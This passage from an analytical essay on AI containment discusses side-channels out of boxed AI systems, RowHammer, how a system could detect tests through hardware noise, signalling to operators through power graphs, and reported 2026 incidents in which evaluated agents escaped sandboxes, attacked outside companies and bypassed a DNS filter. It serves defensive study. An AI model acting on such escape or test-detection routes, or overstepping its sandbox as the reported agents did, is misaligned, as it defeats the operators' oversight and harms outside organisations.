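The chance of a leak is 73 per cent if each of the three probabilities is 0.9, and one in a thousand if each is 0.1. These values are invented, but both are compatible with premises 1 to 3. The experiments are a reason to raise *p*(*C*). They are evidence about *p*(*F*) only for searches that get feedback, and they provide no evidence about *p*(*L*).

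The risk of a leak also depends on the number of possible channels. If a room has 20 unlisted channels and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of allowing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Bostrom's question about how many subtle vulnerabilities might exist is therefore sensible, but nobody has a good way to count unlisted channels.

He suggests learning from experience instead. Each time a seemingly foolproof design turns out to have a flaw, people should trust the next design less. That's reasonable, but how much less depends on which cases they hear about. Suppose that 100 organisations build sealed rooms and five of the rooms leak. If all five leaks are published along with five successes, readers see a failure rate of 50 per cent, ten times the true one. Leaks that nobody notices make the failure rate look lower than it is.

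The importance of the missing proof depends on what the barrier is for. Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment in their 2017 guidelines. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, and medium containment adds a modest burden. Users of heavy containment assume that the system will manage any exploit that seems theoretically possible, so they want strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get round the barrier. Premises 1 to 3 are a serious objection to anyone who claims to have met that standard with a list of channels. They hardly affect the case for light containment, which nobody claims is airtight.

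One proposal for heavy containment is to run the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer's currents and emissions then depend on encrypted values, which reveal nothing to an observer without the key. The encrypted program cannot control those values, so it has no obvious way to shape an emission into a message. This would deal with many outward physical channels at once, without anyone having to list them. But the method slows computation enormously, and the machine that decrypts the answers still needs protection.

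### Searching without a score

The most direct objection to premise 2 is that Thompson's search had 250,000 scores to guide it, while an isolated AI system that varies its activity to try to send a signal through a wall doesn't normally find out whether anything arrived. Without that feedback, an evolutionary algorithm would search at random.

A system that understands physics wouldn't have to search blindly. It could work out that a changing workload changes the current it draws, and that changing currents radiate. The 2017 guidelines therefore count texts on physics, computing and the system's own hardware as sensitive information that operators may want to withhold. People disagree about how much this would achieve. Babcock and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who has speculated that a superintelligent mind could infer much of how the world works from very little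 data. They contrast him with Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who has argued that knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

But a system that reasons from textbooks will mostly find the effects described in them, and engineers can read about those too. The unidentified timing effect in the tone discriminator was not a textbook effect, and a system that had only read about chips would probably need measurements to find anything similar. So the reply is strongest for well-known channels that engineers have neglected to block. For effects that aren't in textbooks, it holds only if the system understands physics better than the people who built the barrier, as some of these writers expect a superintelligence to.

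An isolated AI system may be able to take some measurements from inside the barrier. Many computers have sensors for temperature and voltage, and a program can time its own operations. A system with access to these readings could learn how its activity affects its hardware, though not what passes through the barrier. Operators can remove much of this access, but that makes the machine somewhat harder to maintain, because the people who keep it running use the same readings.

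Feedback can also build up across runs. If a system can leave notes that survive a test, or if developers modify it in response to the results, each run becomes a trial in a longer search. Babcock and colleagues ask for containers that let no information persist between tests and can restore the hardware to a pristine state. Training is harder to contain because it works by carrying information from one trial to the next. If a training score happened to depend on something outside the barrier, it would supply the missing feedback even if nobody intended it to.

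A sender without feedback can sometimes try every combination of frequency and timing instead. A million combinations at one second each would take less than 12 days. This helps only if somebody outside is listening when the right one comes up.

### Senders, receivers and listeners

A fair objection is that the radio circuits are evidence about information getting into a system, while most people who want to isolate an AI system worry about information getting out.

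Sending signals out of an isolated system is physically easy. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI could signal to outside observers by "adjusting details of its computation". This doesn't require an evolved circuit or an unknown physical effect, and engineers already know how to protect against this kind of signalling.

Finding a listener is harder. A radio near the building would pick up the signal only as interference, and a person who heard it would have no reason to think it was a message. Bostrom mentions that radio waves might manipulate electronic objects outside, but the system gains nothing unless a device responds in some useful way. A spy or an accomplice would be listening on purpose. Barriers for the most secure AI facilities are designed with such people in mind, so *p*(*L*) depends largely on how much somebody wants what is inside.

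A system can also pass information to its operators. Bostrom argues that a system stops being isolated as soon as anyone observes it, since information can pass through its power consumption, its memory use or the traces it leaves after a shutdown. In his example, a system might "malfunction" in whatever way made people most likely to switch it on again. The 2017 guidelines mention a system that shapes the graph of its power use to send a message to the researchers who look at it. No shielding can stop this, because the operators want those readings, but they can look at fewer of them or have software summarise them first.

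The receiver could also be another computer. Babcock and colleagues say that experiments that share hardware or run at the same time should be unable to exchange information through side-channels. A test that compares the answers of two supposedly independent copies of a system is much less useful if the copies can communicate.

Information flowing into an isolated system deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. According to the 2016 paper, an AGI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if the test is for a property that it lacks. Any signal that distinguishes a test from ordinary use could therefore spoil the result. If the machines in a laboratory are noisier when the staff are at work, a system sensitive to that noise has a clue about when people are watching. No one has reported an AI system detecting tests or observers through a physical side effect,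 but the radio circuits show that hardware can become sensitive to its surroundings as a by-product of a search for something else.

Operators can test for some inward channels without listing them. Babcock and colleagues would like to describe the operation of an AGI as a series of pure, deterministic function calls, in which the same inputs always give the same outputs. Any randomness should come from a recorded starting number. If operators repeat a run on a different machine in a different building and the outputs differ, something other than the program and its inputs has affected the result. Layzell's radio circuits would have failed this test. Large AI systems often fail it for harmless reasons, such as adding numbers in a different order, so operators would have to remove those differences first. The test also misses any influence that is the same in both buildings, and it can't detect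 outward signals.

### Programs and wiring

Thompson's and Layzell's searches could rewire their hardware, but an AI model normally runs on chips whose wiring was fixed at the factory. In the earlier notation, the search chose the configuration *x*, while a program can choose only the instructions and data that pass through a configuration someone else has chosen and checked. The program can't open a switch to turn a copper track into an aerial, or give two wires a new way to interact.

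This objection applies to much of what the evolved circuits did, but not all of it. A program still decides which parts of the chip are active and when, so it has some control over the currents. It may also be able to reach physical effects that the chip's designers meant to hide from it. The clearest example in the containment literature is RowHammer, which Babcock and colleagues mentioned in 2016. When a program reads certain rows of a memory chip very often, the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to write to. Researchers had triggered it even from JavaScript, the language that web pages use.

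RowHammer is a parasitic effect in the same sense as stray capacitance in the tone discriminator. It is not in the memory's specification, and it arises because components lie close together. Software can use it without changing the wiring. It is better evidence for premise 2 than the evolved circuits because it involves ordinary computers. The evidence is still clearly limited, because the people who discovered RowHammer had access to many chips and many test results, and because the effect changes data inside a machine. That could help a program escape from a sandbox, but it does not carry anything across an air gap.

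The objection fails entirely if the AI system can reconfigure hardware. A system with permission to write an FPGA's configuration bits is in much the same position as Thompson's algorithm, apart from the restrictions in the design tools. Rewriting firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, is a less extreme case. The 2016 paper therefore says that an AGI should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware.

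### Fragile solutions

Several evolved circuits stopped working, or worked less well, when the chip, temperature or nearby equipment changed. This does not show that every channel found by automated search would be too unreliable to matter.

A product has to keep working through such changes, but a leak only has to work on one machine for long enough to carry one message, so a channel could be good enough even if it failed whenever somebody opened a window.

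A fragile channel can also fail halfway through a message. A system without feedback cannot detect the failure, and a listener outside cannot tell it to start again unless there is also an inward channel. The system can repeat the message, but this takes more time.

Defenders also benefit from a trade-off between how obscure an effect is and how reliable it is. They are unlikely to have anticipated an effect that depends on the quirks of one chip, but such an effect is hard to find and easy to disturb. An effect that occurs on every machine, such as the radio waves from switching currents, is easier to rely on, but engineers are more likely to have studied it. The trade-off isn't perfect, since RowHammer affected widely used memory chips and still surprised many people who relied on them. For an isolated facility, robust effects that nobody has noticed yet are probably a bigger worry than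 anything resembling the tone discriminator.

### Ordinary failures

Barriers usually fail for more ordinary reasons, so even someone who accepts the whole argument may doubt that it deserves much attention. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for the main products that isolate programs from one another. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more would be found. People are another weak point. The 2016 paper warns that developers may connect an air-gapped machine to something else just to get round a technical problem. It also describes role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, acting as a boxed AI, persuaded people acting as its guards to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse.

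In July 2026, OpenAI relied on a software sandbox to isolate agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

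Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency described the evaluations as misconfigured, which suggests that the boundary depended on settings rather than a physical gap. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report, an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and sent a query to an outside chatbot before OpenAI stopped the run.

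In all three incidents the agents reached computers elsewhere, so their machines must have had some route to an outside network. None of the incidents tested an air gap or a shielded room, and the accounts do not appear to mention any unplanned hardware effect. The incidents are evidence that capable AI systems can find routes their operators did not intend, which lends some support to premise 2. But those routes were in software and networks, where an agent can see immediately whether an attempt worked.

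The ordinary failures should come first, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a facility has a 10 per cent chance per year of a leak through software or staff, and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of one through an unlisted physical channel. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or 10.09 per cent. Blocking every physical channel would reduce it to 10 per cent, while halving the ordinary risk would reduce it to about 5.1 per cent. The priorities would be the same for any facility whose ordinary risk is much larger than its physical risk.

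That order can change as a facility improves. Once its operators have removed the network, screened the staff and restricted the output, the physical channels make up more of the remaining risk. Babcock and colleagues recommend several overlapping layers of protection, so that a flaw in one does not let the system escape, but software layers don't reduce the physical risk, because a signal in the power line bypasses all of them.

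The incidents also support physical isolation. With no network connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face or the chatbot, whatever flaws their sandbox had. But an air gap would not have made the evaluations trustworthy. Both containment papers stress that disconnecting a computer does not protect its test results or monitoring systems from the program running on it. Agents on the same internal network could also still have exchanged messages.

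Bostrom's advice is compatible with all of this. He thinks physical confinement is easy to implement, works with many kinds of AI system and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. He worries that it could give people a false sense of security, which they can avoid by treating it as "icing on the cake" rather than as their main precaution.

### An impossibility argument from computing

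People sometimes confuse the argument about unlisted channels with a mathematical one that has a similar-sounding conclusion. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) starts from Bostrom's classification of control methods, in which boxing means limiting a system's sensors and its means of acting. The paper's own argument concerns what one program can compute about another, and does not depend on radio waves, stray capacitance or any other physical effect.

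Suppose a program, Harm(*P*, *D*), always correctly determined whether running program *P* on data *D* would harm people. For any harmless program *T* with input *I*, we could build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Harm could therefore determine whether any such program *T* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Harm therefore cannot exist, and neither can a containment procedure that relies on it to let every harmless program run and stop every harmful one.

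The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about all possible programs. A checker may still be right about many programs, and it can avoid dangerous mistakes by rejecting any program it can't prove harmless, though it will then reject many harmless ones too. Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory and time. A real computer that operators switch off after an hour does stop, although predicting what it will do in that hour may still be infeasible.

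A limit on a channel's capacity holds for every program the machine could run, including those that no checker could classify, because a physical barrier works without predicting what a program will do. The computability argument therefore gives no reason to doubt such a limit, but the circuits do, because they suggest that the signal might be travelling by some other route. The circuits have no bearing on whether a checker can exist, since Turing's theorem would still hold even if every physical channel were known.
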